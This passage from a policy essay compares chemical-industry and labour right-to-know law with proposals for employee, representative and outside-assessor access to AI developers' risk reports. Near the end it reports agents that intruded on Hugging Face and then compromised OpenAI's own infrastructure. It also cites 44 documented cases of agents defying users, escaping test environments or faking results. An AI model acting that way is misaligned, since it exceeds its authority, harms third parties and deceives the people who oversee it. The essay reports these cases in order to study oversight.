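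The majority also relied on the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which for toxic materials requires the standard that "most adequately assures, to the extent feasible" that no employee suffers serious harm to health. The majority took this to mean that Congress had already put workers' health ahead of competing interests, and that the Secretary could not weigh it again against the commercial value of secrets. This part of the ruling applies least well to AI, because an employee who asks a developer for an unredacted risk report has no similar command from Congress to rely on, and the people most at risk from a dangerous model are usually members of the public rather than employees.

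The dissenter, Judge James McGirr Kelly, would have upheld the restriction. He saw little if any benefit in giving secret chemical names to workers or their agents, and agreed with the Secretary that health professionals were best placed to advise them. He also thought the Secretary had to look after the interests of companies that owned trade secrets, almost as a trustee would. He objected that the majority had given access to everyone in the workplace willing to sign a confidentiality agreement, but this was an exaggeration, because a worker would still have to show a health need in writing.

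The judges' underlying disagreement was over which side had to justify its position. Judge Kelly asked why every employee should have access, while the majority expected the Secretary to justify excluding employees. There was little evidence either way, so the outcome depended on which side had to produce it. The ruling therefore doesn't prove that workers make good use of chemical names. The majority decided only that the Secretary had failed to justify excluding workers, and it took its account of their successes from the union's brief without describing any.

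### What counted as secret, and the agreement that survived

OSHA had based its definition of a trade secret on the *Restatement of Torts*, a 1939 summary of American common law that many state courts followed. The *Restatement* defined a trade secret as information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who do not know or use the information. OSHA added the words "including chemical name or other unique chemical identifier" in brackets. It explained that a name would remain secret even if a competitor could discover it by analysing the product, as long as the competitor had not done so.

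The majority held that OSHA's definition of a trade secret gave companies more protection than state law did, and that the Secretary had no authority to grant the extra protection. Information that others can easily duplicate is not a trade secret under the *Restatement*. The court told OSHA to write a new definition that excluded any chemical identity readily discoverable through reverse engineering (analyzing the finished product).

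Wright had described the problem at OSHA's hearings. A supplier takes an ordinary solvent, adds another to make it harder to ignite, and sells the blend as a secret formula for three times the cost of the ingredients. Any competitor could have the blend analysed, so the supplier is in effect keeping the secret only from the workers who use it.

An AI developer's claim to secrecy could fail in a similar way if outsiders could find the weakness by querying the public model. But most of the safety information described so far would still qualify as secret, because nobody can recover an incident log or an unreleased model's test results by using a company's products. The risk of misuse, which the chemical cases did not involve, would also remain a reason for secrecy even where a weakness was no longer much of a trade secret.

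The court upheld the confidentiality agreement, including its liquidated-damages clause, which sets in advance the sum that a person must pay for breaking the agreement. Such a clause is useful when the loss from a leak would be hard to calculate. Unions had objected that there was no evidence of workers or unions ever abusing a secret, and that none of their witnesses would sign such a clause. A representative of the flavour and fragrance industries thought the clauses were useless because few worker representatives could pay, and because a company would struggle to prove that a competitor had not discovered the formula independently.

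As a compromise, OSHA let companies include a reasonable estimate of the likely damages in the confidentiality agreement, but not demand a penalty bond, which would have required money up front and shut out anyone who didn't have it. The majority noted these limits and observed that confidentiality agreements were a well-accepted way of sharing trade secrets while protecting their owners. It did not ask for evidence that workers would leak secrets without an agreement, so it scrutinized the agreement less strictly than the exclusion of people who weren't health professionals. The difference makes sense because a worker can satisfy the agreement by signing it and keeping her word, but can get past the exclusion only by becoming a health professional.

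### How a request works

On 27 November 1985, OSHA (1985) published an interim rule that let employees and their representatives ask for secret chemical names on the same terms as health professionals. The rule deleted the bracketed words from the definition and listed six factors for judging a company's claim, including how widely the information was known, what the company did to guard it, and how easily others could discover it.

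Five days later, OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1985) proposed adding occupational health nurses to the list of professionals. At the time, nurses could get a secret chemical name to treat someone in an emergency, but for preventive work they counted as non-specialists. OSHA thus had trouble deciding who was qualified even in a field with established professions. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1986), the final rule, kept access for employees and their representatives and added the nurses.

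An example adapted from a textile company's comments to OSHA shows why a name can matter and how someone would get it. A mill worker uses two products. The data sheet for one lists xylene, with a recommended limit of 100 parts per million (ppm) in the air. The sheet for the other says only that it contains a chlorinated solvent whose name is a trade secret. It is in fact trichloroethane, with a limit of 350 ppm. When people breathe in a mixture, OSHA adds up each chemical's share of its own limit, and the total must not exceed 1:

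$$\frac{C_1}{L_1}+\frac{C_2}{L_2}\le 1$$

Here *C* is the amount of a chemical in the air and *L* is its limit. If the air contains 60 ppm of xylene, the total is 0.6 and the mill seems safe. If it also contains 175 ppm of trichloroethane, the total rises by 0.5 to 1.1, which is over the limit of 1. Without a chemical's name, nobody at the mill knows what to measure or which limit to use.

1. She writes to the maker of the second product and says which of the seven health needs she has. In this case, she wants to test the air and choose protective equipment.
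2. She explains why only the name will do. The maker might offer other information instead, such as advice on monitoring exposure, so she has to say why that would not be enough. She points out that solvents of the same general class have different limits.
3. She describes how she will keep the name confidential, and signs an agreement to use it only for the health purpose and to disclose it to nobody except OSHA.
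4. The maker has 30 days to reply. If it refuses, it must do so in writing, with evidence that the name is a trade secret, its specific reasons, and an explanation of how other information would meet her need.
5. She can send the request and the refusal to OSHA, which considers whether the secret is genuine, whether she has a real health need and whether she can protect the name. If she succeeds on all three, or if the name is not a genuine secret, OSHA can issue a citation against the maker.
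6. The maker can contest the citation before an independent review commission, where a judge can read the disputed papers in private.

The maker's best reply would be to offer an air test that doesn't reveal the chemical's name, which is hard here because a test for trichloroethane would identify it. Under the 1983 rule, even with an equally good case, the worker could have received nothing until she found a hygienist to make the request for her.

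Workers don't need to know a product's manufacturing process or exact proportions, and OSHA's 1980s rule did not require companies to disclose secret processes or percentages on request. Many of the industry's most valuable secrets were of those kinds, so excluding them made it much easier for manufacturers to tolerate wider access to chemical names. According to the training company OSHAcademy, employees and their representatives can still make requests under the version that followed a 2024 update, and those requests can now also cover exact concentrations or concentration ranges.

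According to the LSU Law Center's *Trade Secrets*, a person who has learned a secret name may give it to OSHA, even if the agreement forbids this, when she thinks workplace safety requires it. But under the 1985 rule she must tell the company beforehand or at the same time. An employee who fears retaliation might then say nothing, so an AI developer that copied the procedure would do well to omit that requirement.

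OSHA estimated that employees' requests under the new right would cost companies only $1.7 million to $2.5 million a year, adding 1.1% to 1.6% to the standard's existing cost. The estimate relied on guesses about how many workers would ask. OSHA did have some evidence that demand would be low, since complaints by employees who had been refused information under the 1980 rule led to only about 20 citations a year.

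After the Steelworkers went back to court, OSHA extended the standard to all industries in August 1987 (*United Steelworkers of America v. Pendergrass*, Third Circuit, 1988). A 2002 rule for mines gives miners and their representatives the same right to a written answer within 30 days (reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, 2002).

### *Detroit Edison* and the union's psychologist

Six years before *Auchter*, the US Supreme Court had approved limiting access to specialists in a dispute about aptitude tests. In 1971 Detroit Edison, a Michigan electricity company, had six instrument maintenance jobs to fill at a power plant. All ten employees from the plant who applied failed the tests, and the company gave the jobs to people from elsewhere. The applicants' union filed a grievance because its contract gave preference to senior employees unless candidates' abilities differed significantly.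 The union asked for the test questions, the applicants' answer sheets and the scores with names attached.

The company had already given the union an outside consultant's report and studies of how well the tests predicted job performance. During arbitration it added sample questions, details of the scoring, and the scores with names removed. It also offered to release the named score of anyone who consented, and later to give the questions and answer sheets to a psychologist of the union's choice. The union refused both offers. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the law on collective bargaining, ordered the company to hand everything directly to the union, which would have to keep the questions secret from past and future test-takers.

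The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that order in *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), by five votes to four on the questions and answer sheets and six to three on the named scores. The majority held that a union that needs information for a grievance is not automatically entitled to it in the form it wants. What an employer must provide depends on the circumstances of the case.

The majority's reasons had a lot to do with how tests work. Detroit Edison had shown that its tests predicted performance and that they would stop doing so if applicants knew the questions in advance. At the U.S. Supreme Court hearing, the company's lawyer said that if the test were suspect, a psychologist chosen by the union should examine it, but that general disclosure "ruins the validity of the test". The union represented the people who might take the test next, so the company had a particular reason to worry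 about giving it the questions. OSHA had no comparable reason to worry about telling workers the name of a solvent.

The Board's safeguards were also weak. The union had not been a party to the appeals court case, so it was doubtful that a court could punish it for ignoring the conditions. There was no penalty for a careless leak, which the majority considered the most realistic danger. The chemical rule, by contrast, required each reader to sign a contract that the company could enforce.

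On the named scores, the company had evidence that low scorers had previously been harassed and had left. The U.S. Supreme Court majority considered it a minimal burden for the union to ask its own members for consent. The majority also found no sign that the company had invented its concern for privacy to obstruct the union.

Justice Byron White wrote the main dissent. He thought the union, which had represented Detroit Edison employees since about 1943, had every reason to keep its word. He objected more strongly to making the union hire an expert at all. He argued that a psychologist might be unnecessary, that the cost might deter a union from requesting information it was entitled to, and that the law gave the job of pursuing grievances to the employees' chosen representative. The Board would have let the union decide whether it needed an expert. Justice John Paul Stevens, who sided with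 White on the test questions and with the majority on the scores, called both issues close.

The arbitration is some evidence for the company's side. The arbitrator never saw the tests, but he concluded from the company's own statistics that the pass mark was too high. He ordered the company to reconsider three applicants who had scored between 9.3 and 10.3, and one of them got a promotion. He also thought the lack of access had not hurt the union's case. An administrative judge at the Board disagreed, because the union had been unable to check the questions for bias or the answer sheets for scoring errors. The summaries and statistics that exposed the bad pass mark might not have revealed a bad question.

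After the ruling, the Sixth Circuit refused in *National Labor Relations Board v. Detroit Edison Company* to enforce the order to deliver the tests directly to the union. Courts still cite the case, and the citation list in Syfert's *Detroit Edison Co. v. Nat'l Labor Relations Bd* includes a federal appeals decision from 2024. The case's rule on the duty to share information applies to private employers generally, so a union at an AI developer could rely on it, but only for information relevant to representing its members.

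### When excluding non-specialists is justified

The two courts overruled federal agencies in opposite directions. OSHA had given workers too little access without evidence, and the Labor Board had given a union too much despite the company's evidence. The laws involved were different, and neither ruling sets out a general test. Read together, though, they suggest that a company that wants to show raw information only to specialists should be able to meet five conditions:

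- The information is really secret, and the company can document the harm that disclosure would cause.
- The excluded people pose a risk that specialists do not, and an enforceable confidentiality agreement would not deal with it.
- The excluded people can get help from a specialist of their own choosing, at a price they can afford and early enough to prevent harm.
- They receive everything else that can be shared without giving the secret away.
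- Somebody outside the company can review a refusal.

Detroit Edison's case was strong on all of these points, although White disputed the cost of the psychologist and the risk from the union. The chemical rule failed on two, the risk supposedly posed by the people it excluded and their access to specialists, and it defined secrets too broadly.

AI developers have at least one kind of information that closely resembles Detroit Edison's tests. If the questions in a safety test get onto the public internet, they may end up in the data used to train later models. A model could then score well because it had been trained on the answers, and the test would no longer measure what it was supposed to. A developer could reasonably restrict the questions to a few testers if other employees saw the scores and a description of what the test covered, and could have their own expert review the questions.

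A method for defeating a weapons filter is harder to classify. Neither ruling suggests that an ordinary employee is more likely to leak it than a specialist. But in both cases the harm from a leak fell mainly on the company or its test-takers, and damages could in principle make up for some of it. No contract can compensate the public for a biological attack, so a developer could justify a very short list of readers even if every employee were equally trustworthy. OSHA made the same argument from numbers, with much less at stake. The argument supports limiting the method to a small group chosen for what its members can do about the weakness, but it doesn't justify hiding the weakness's existence from everyone else.

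A developer would have trouble applying the condition about specialists to most incident logs and risk assessments. A union that doubted a chemical company's data sheet could hire an industrial hygienist who had never worked for that company, and hygienists belong to a recognised profession with its own training. No comparable licence exists for judging whether a model's safeguards are adequate, so the developer would probably decide who qualified. Many of the people who know a model well enough to interpret its logs work for the company that built it, and some of them wrote the assessment that a worried employee would want checked.

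## The case for access by all employees and their representatives

Some people think every employee, and anyone employees choose to represent them, should have access to safety information, whatever their job or training. A company has a financial reason to play down the dangers of what it sells, so they think it shouldn't also choose who checks its claims. Under need-to-know access, managers make that choice. Limiting access to specialists would often leave it with the company too, because the AI developer would decide who counts as a specialist.

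Taken literally, access by all employees would let every employee read every document. None of the laws supporters can cite goes that far. Most provide access through representatives and let the employer keep some secrets.

### The 2024 letter asked for a right to speak

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The letter argued that AI companies know a great deal that the public doesn't about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how likely various harms are, but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell civil society. It argued that until governments oversee the companies effectively,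 employees are among the few people who can hold them accountable, and that broad confidentiality agreements keep those employees quiet. The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, because it focuses on illegal acts and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

They asked companies for four commitments:

- Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by interfering with pay or shares they had already earned.
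- They would set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as trade secrets were "appropriately protected".
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The signatories also accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and should try the anonymous channel first once an adequate one existed.

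The four commitments all concern what employees may do with information they already have, and none would give them access to more. A researcher who has read a failed test result would be freer to warn people about it, but an engineer on another team who has only heard a rumour of the result would still have no right to see it. Anthropic's promises about how staff can raise safety concerns do not provide such access either.

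The signatories' reasoning supports wider access, though they don't demand it. Employees who are supposed to hold a company accountable to the public will do it badly if only a few of them can see what is going on. But a supporter of need-to-know access could consistently sign the letter, so it is weak evidence that AI staff want wider access. Unions in the chemical industry asked for much more than the signatories did.

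### What unions won from 3M, Colgate and Borden

In 1977, the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers union began a national programme to help its local branches investigate hazards. The branch at a 3M plant in Cottage Grove, Minnesota, asked the company for statistics on illness and death among employees, the generic names of all substances at the plant, the results of medical studies, a list of the contaminants 3M monitored, and data on exposure to heat and radiation. It offered to accept the information in whatever written form suited the company.

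3M refused the union's entire request in March 1978. It said it kept no statistics on illness and death, that the names would not help the union and might reveal trade secrets, and that the union should rely on the company to keep employees safe. Colgate-Palmolive turned down a nearly identical request in Kansas City, where the plant manager called it a "fishing expedition". Borden Chemical, in Fremont, California, had refused since 1976 to give another union a list of its raw materials.

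The National Labor Relations Board ruled in April 1982 that all three companies had broken the law on collective bargaining. The D.C. Circuit enforced the Board's orders in full in *Oil, Chemical & Atomic Workers Local Union No. 6-418 v. NLRB* (1983). The companies had to hand over everything the unions had requested except trade secrets and medical records that would identify individuals. They also had to negotiate in good faith over the conditions under which the unions could see the trade secrets.

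The companies had argued that the unions could not point to any particular problem, but the court replied that they didn't need to. Each union had a contract with health and safety clauses, and it could not check that the employer was complying with them without knowing what its members were breathing. The court called the idea that a union must rely on an employer's good intentions about health "patently fallacious". Borden's union had also planned to consult outside experts, and without the list it had nothing to show them. In this case non-specialists needed the raw information to find a specialist, so access for specialists and access for everyone else need not conflict.

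At 3M, trade secrets covered a tiny fraction of the names the union wanted, yet the company used them as a reason to refuse the whole list. An AI developer could likewise withhold a long risk report because it contains a few sensitive passages. Under the Board's remedy, which would suit that case well, the developer would release the rest of the report now and negotiate over those passages.

The orders were less useful for obtaining the secrets themselves. The court thought that if the two sides could find conditions that protected the secrets, an employer who still refused would probably be breaking the law. If they could find none, the Board might have to accept the refusal. The court declined to say how it would strike the balance. Gevertz argued in a 1980s law review note that this approach could unduly restrict unions' access to information and the subjects they could bargain over.

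The process was also slow. The 3M branch made its request in October 1977, and by the end of June 1983 it had won a right to negotiate over the secret chemical names. Chemicals stay in use for decades, so the names would still have mattered. A developer may replace a model within months, so a union that waited more than five years for a test result would probably learn about a model no longer in use.

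### Hazard analyses at chemical plants

The nearest American equivalent to an AI risk report is probably the process hazard analysis. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a 1992 rule, requires one at plants that hold large quantities of toxic, flammable or explosive chemicals. The employer must identify what could go wrong, which earlier incidents could have ended in catastrophe, and what would happen if the safety controls failed.

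Employers must consult employees and their representatives while preparing these analyses, and must let them see the finished versions and everything else the rule requires the company to write. The analysis team must include at least one employee with experience of the process in question. After a serious incident or near miss, the company must start investigating within 48 hours and then review the report with everyone whose work it affects, including contractors' staff.

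The rule gives access regardless of trade secrets only to people who compile the technical information, help with the hazard analysis, write operating procedures, investigate incidents, plan for emergencies or audit compliance. The employer must give them whatever information they need, but may ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else can read the hazard analysis, but has to request any trade secrets in it through the procedure for chemical names.

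This is a sensible compromise. The employer can't use secrecy to obstruct its investigators, and an ordinary employee can see enough of the analysis to judge whether requesting the rest is worth the effort.

The rule also covers contractors who do maintenance, repair or specialty work near the process, though not cleaners or caterers. The plant's owner must tell the contracting firm about known fire, explosion and toxic-release hazards connected with its work, and the firm must tell the owner about any hazards its workers find. A similar requirement for contracting firms to report hazards could have helped Anthropic while its biological filters were off on its contractor platforms, because a contractor who noticed would have had a way to report it.

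OSHA doesn't require companies to count trade secret leaks under the rule. If it did, more than 30 years of records would make it much easier to estimate how often ordinary employees give secrets away.

### British representatives and the offshore safety case

Britain gives safety representatives, rather than all employees, access to safety documents. Under the *Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977*, a trade union that the employer recognises can appoint representatives from among the staff. They may inspect and copy any document the employer must keep under health and safety law, except health records of identifiable people.

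The employer must also give them any other information it has that they need for their role, with some exceptions. It can withhold information whose disclosure would endanger national security or break another law, information about an individual who hasn't consented, and information it gathered for legal proceedings. It can also withhold information whose disclosure would cause "substantial injury" to the business, unless the injury would come from the information's effect on health, safety or welfare. The natural reading is that a company can't withhold a finding just because the danger it describes would be bad for business. The same wording in an AI law would let a developer withhold a training method but not an embarrassing test result.

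Enforcement is the weak point. The regulations let representatives complain to a tribunal if the employer refuses them time off or pay, but not if it refuses them a document. In that case, they depend on the regulator choosing to intervene.

The rules for oil and gas platforms are stronger. The UK Government's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* (1989) came into force the year after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The whole workforce, including contractors, elects representatives whether or not there is a union. Each constituency has between 3 and 40 people. If two representatives think there is an imminent risk of serious injury, the platform's manager has to send a report to a government inspector, and the representatives can write to the inspector themselves.

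Each platform must have a safety case, like those that OpenAI introduced for its models in 2026 but covering the platform's major hazards. The UK Government amended the offshore regulations in 1992 to give representatives three things:

1. They receive a written summary of the safety case, including any repairs or other remedial work and the date by which it will be done.
2. They can read the whole document.
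3. They can have copies of particular parts if they need them for their work and the summary and the reading copy aren't enough.

A representative may read the whole safety case but keep only the parts she can show she needs. The regulations' "substantial injury" exception applies to the general duty to supply information, not to the right to read the safety case. An employer or operator that fails to comply commits a criminal offence unless it can prove that it took all due care and did not consent to the failure.

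Offshore inspections in Britain give some evidence of how this works in practice. According to SHP's *HSE encouraged by offshore safety-rep findings* (2011), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, inspected 41 installations in 2010. It was satisfied with 23 and sent formal letters demanding improvements after inspecting the other 18. On 13 occasions representatives said the operator informed them but did not really consult them, and some representatives had not had basic training. Jake Molloy of the RMT union said the industry was failing to involve workers, while the head of HSE's offshore division found the results encouraging. HSE's guidance for inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety representatives and safety committee) regulations 1989*, still says that consultation over changes to safety cases has not always been effective.

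These inspections measured whether operators followed the rules, so they can't show whether access prevented accidents. They do suggest that giving representatives a document is easier than making managers listen to their comments on it.

### Works councils and the duty of confidence

In much of continental Europe, employees elect works councils, which the employer must inform and consult. The European Union's *Directive 2002/14/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) sets minimum requirements for businesses with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, and each country chooses which threshold to apply. The requirements cover the state of the business, employment prospects and major changes to how people work. They do not cover the safety of the company's products, so a council at an AI developer could not use the directive alone to demand test results showing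 whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The directive is still a useful model for handling secrets. Representatives, and any experts who help them, may not reveal what the employer tells them in confidence, even after they leave office. In specific cases, an employer may withhold information if, by objective criteria, sharing it would seriously harm the business. Every country must let a court or administrative body review an employer's decision to require confidentiality or withhold information.

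Countries can vary these confidentiality rules. Irish law, in the Law Reform Commission's consolidated text, lets representatives pass confidential information to employees and others who are also under a duty of confidence. In Sweden, according to worker-participation.eu, the employer can negotiate over confidentiality. For councils that represent multinational companies' staff across borders, the European Union's *Directive 2009/38/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) lets a country require management to get official permission before withholding information. This requirement makes a big difference in practice because the employer has to start the proceedings, and the representatives don't need to know what they are missing.

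German law goes beyond the European minimum. The employer must give its works council comprehensive information in good time and show it documents on request. Council members must not disclose business secrets that the employer has expressly marked as confidential, but they can discuss them with one another. The committee that handles financial matters has weaker rights, since the employer may withhold documents from it if sharing them would endanger trade secrets. A panel with equal numbers from each side and an independent chair settles disputes about financial information. If a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law treats an expert as necessary. This rule was written for workplaces that use AI on their own staff, so it would not automatically cover models that a company builds for customers.

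Works councils also provide the best available evidence on whether employee representatives leak. *EWC Confidential* (Meylemans and De Spiegelaere, 2020) cites 2007 research that found real breaches of confidence in European Works Councils were exceptional. It also cites a 2016 survey covering 37 councils, in which 15% of employers strongly agreed that informing and consulting the council led to breaches, compared with 2% of employees. The survey reports opinions from a small sample, and each side has an interest in its answer. But 15% is a low figure for the side that worries more, especially since councils hear about mergers and closures, which are worth money to anyone who leaks them early.

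Excessive secrecy looks like the more common problem. In a survey of 1,635 representatives, 39.4% said management often refused to give information on grounds of confidentiality, and 33.7% felt limited in what they could tell the employees they represented. Those who reported refusals were more likely to feel limited (51.1%, compared with 24.1% of the others). In three of the four councils that the researchers studied closely, management gave late and minimal information and then imposed strict secrecy on it.

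Relations with management may explain much of this. Among representatives who called the relationship hostile, 72.4% said that management withheld information, compared with 24.3% of those who strongly disagreed that it was hostile. Representatives on bad terms with management may also be quicker to report a refusal. The survey covered only representatives, and a trade union research institute published it, so the figures are little help in judging how many refusals were justified.

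### The objection that the public bears the risk

All of these rights protect people from dangers in their own workplace. The 3M employees worked with the chemicals that their union wanted to identify. The offshore rules define health and safety as the health and safety of the workforce, and OSHA's rule on medical and exposure records covers the records of exposed employees. Even the process-safety rule defines a catastrophic release as one that seriously endangers employees in the workplace. An Anthropic salesperson is no more likely than anyone else to die from a weapon that a model helped someone build. If the right to know comes from exposure, employees of AI developers have no better claim to it than the rest of the public.

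This is mostly right as a statement of current law. A US union that cited the 3M case to get a developer's weapons tests would have to explain how those tests relate to its members' working conditions. The D.C. Circuit described the relevance test as lenient, requiring only probable or potential relevance, but the information must still be relevant to something the union bargains over.

Employees have been given safety information partly because they are exposed to hazards and partly because they are in a good position to notice what has gone wrong. OSHA said it needed a process-safety rule because its existing standards concentrated on routine or daily exposure and did not address the precautions needed to prevent large accidental releases. Under that rule, investigators get access to trade secrets because of the work they do, and an accident they prevent might otherwise have killed people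 outside the plant as well. This reasoning applies to AI without much adjustment.

Another reply relies on laws that give information to the public directly. New Jersey's 1983 Worker and Community Right to Know Act made companies disclose hazardous substances to their employees and the surrounding community. Business groups sued, arguing that OSHA's new chemical standard had displaced the state law. In *New Jersey State Chamber of Commerce v. Hughey* (1985), the Third Circuit agreed about the workplace provisions as they applied to manufacturers, but let the state keep provisions that protected the community from environmental hazards. In 1986, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people living nearby, Congress passed a national law that requires companies to report hazardous chemicals to local emergency planners and fire departments. A company can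 claim a chemical's name as a trade secret, but it must justify the claim to the Environmental Protection Agency.

These laws show that a danger to neighbours can override some commercial secrecy. They offer only limited support for employee access, because the information goes to officials and residents. A government could apply the same principle to AI by making developers report to a regulator, without giving staff any more access than they have now.

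Supporters of employee access need to explain why reporting to a regulator isn't enough. Their best answer is that somebody has to notice when a report is incomplete. A fire inspector can walk up to a storage tank and read the label, but a regulator reading an AI risk report can't see a failed test that the company left out. An employee who saw the test can notice the omission by reading the report.

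Some laws already protect employees who report dangers to the public, even if the employees are not in danger themselves. California's SB 53 does this for employees of AI developers who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it doesn't give them a right to see any information.

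This argument supports giving access to enough people to catch omissions, and choosing them independently of management. It doesn't obviously require every employee to read every document. Once a few hundred people from different parts of a company have read a report, another thousand readers will probably find fewer new mistakes than the first hundred did, while each still adds some risk of a leak. The case for telling everyone is stronger for short findings, such as "the filters were off on this platform", because nobody can predict which employee knows the fact that makes a finding important.

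### What this would require at an AI developer

At a developer with a union, the first step would be a contract clause that gives the union a role, such as reviewing each risk report through a joint committee. The 3M, Colgate and Borden contracts all had health and safety clauses, which helped to show why the information was relevant. A developer might not have to agree to such a clause, since the law obliges employers to bargain over wages, hours and working conditions, and a danger to the public may not count as any of these. If it did agree, it would immediately hand over everything that wasn't secret. The two sides would then settle conditions for the rest, such as having named union officials sign a confidentiality agreement and read the material on a company machine. For material like the test questions in *Detroit Edison*, the union could send its own expert. The contract should also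 name an arbitrator and set a deadline of weeks, since the Board took more than four years to rule on 3M's refusal.

A developer without a union could copy the offshore elections. With constituencies of no more than 40 employees, a company with 5,000 employees would need at least 125 representatives. Anthropic already promises that at least 200 employees will see its unredacted risk reports. Staff could elect 125 of these readers, so that management no longer picked them all, without increasing the total. The company would have to give representatives paid time for the work and pay for their training, as offshore employers do.

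Contractors are harder to include. The roughly 50,000 people who had access to Anthropic's rating platforms would need 1,250 representatives under the offshore formula, which is probably too many to be given confidential documents. The company could instead tell each vendor about known risks connected with its work and require vendors to report any risks their workers notice, as chemical plants do.

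The offshore right to read, combined with the process-safety rule for people who do the safety work, would produce something like this:

| Information | Every employee | Representatives | Staff doing the safety work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk report | A summary and the lightly redacted text | The full text to read, and copies of the parts they need | The full text |
| Incident investigation | The findings | The full report, without customers' private data | Everything, including the logs |
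| Method for defeating a weapons filter | That a weakness exists, once announcing it is safe | The same, plus what the company is doing about it and by when | The method |
| Training methods and model design | Any effect on safety | Details on a written request, under a confidentiality agreement | Whatever their analysis requires |

The third row needs an exception for information that outsiders could misuse. The chemical and labour rules have no such exception, apart from the British one for national security. Developers could easily abuse the new exception, since information about most weaknesses might help an attacker. Somebody outside the company would have to read the withheld passage and decide whether the exception applies. Under the stricter European option, the developer would have to ask that person before withholding anything.

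## The case for outside assessors instead of wider employee access

If outsiders have to read the withheld passages anyway, a developer could let them check the rest of its safety information too. A few independent experts would sign confidentiality agreements, see nearly all of that information and publish their conclusions. Supporters of this approach think employees and the public would then not need the raw material. A developer with 5,000 employees would be trusting perhaps six more people with its secrets, rather than much of its workforce.

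Unlike many of the specialists who could interpret a developer's logs, METR's staff don't work for the developer. They can also compare companies, because METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR is funded mainly by donations, says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept a lot of free use of the companies' models.

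To replace wider employee access, assessors would have to notice when a company's account is wrong or incomplete, and tell people. METR did this twice in 2026. In May, METR (2026) argued that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. In November, after reading both the public and private versions of the August report, METR wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration" in Anthropic's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

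### What developers let METR see

METR's broadest exercise ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR then wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.

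No company could veto the public report. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and considered the lack of a veto an improvement on earlier arrangements in which companies had to approve certain reports. But until a company had approved the disclosure of its information, it could leave the exercise for any reason, and its departure would be kept secret. All four named companies stayed to the end, but the public can't tell whether any others started and left.

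METR stated at the top of the report that, except where the text noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR itself judged what was important, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It openly said it did this because its work depends on good relations with them.

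The inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion was much narrower. OpenAI invited METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they had planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in total. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

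OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that its agents had exchanged. It also limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The assessors therefore spent their six days studying the agents' actions rather than what the managers knew, which is at issue in California's lawsuit.

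OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The team's private report included more than 100 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. METR again stated that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR also admitted it had worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. It said this worry had affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its findings.

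OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions METR's work as a third-party assessment that informed the company's own analysis. The assessors had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was outside their scope. A reader who sees METR's name in a company document can easily assume that METR vouches for the rest of it.

METR had asked for more in a proposal for investigating such incidents, which it published on 28 July, the day before the first visit. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. It wanted independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst cases, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training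 data.

### The October dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside assessors should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what assessors published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some assessors had apparently moved on.

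The companies feared that assessors working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. One proposed precaution was to have company employees watch the assessors at work. Another was to bar assessors from working inside two developers at the same time. Either precaution would weaken the case for using assessors instead of employees, since staff won't speak freely in front of a company observer, and an assessor confined to one developer is less able to compare developers.

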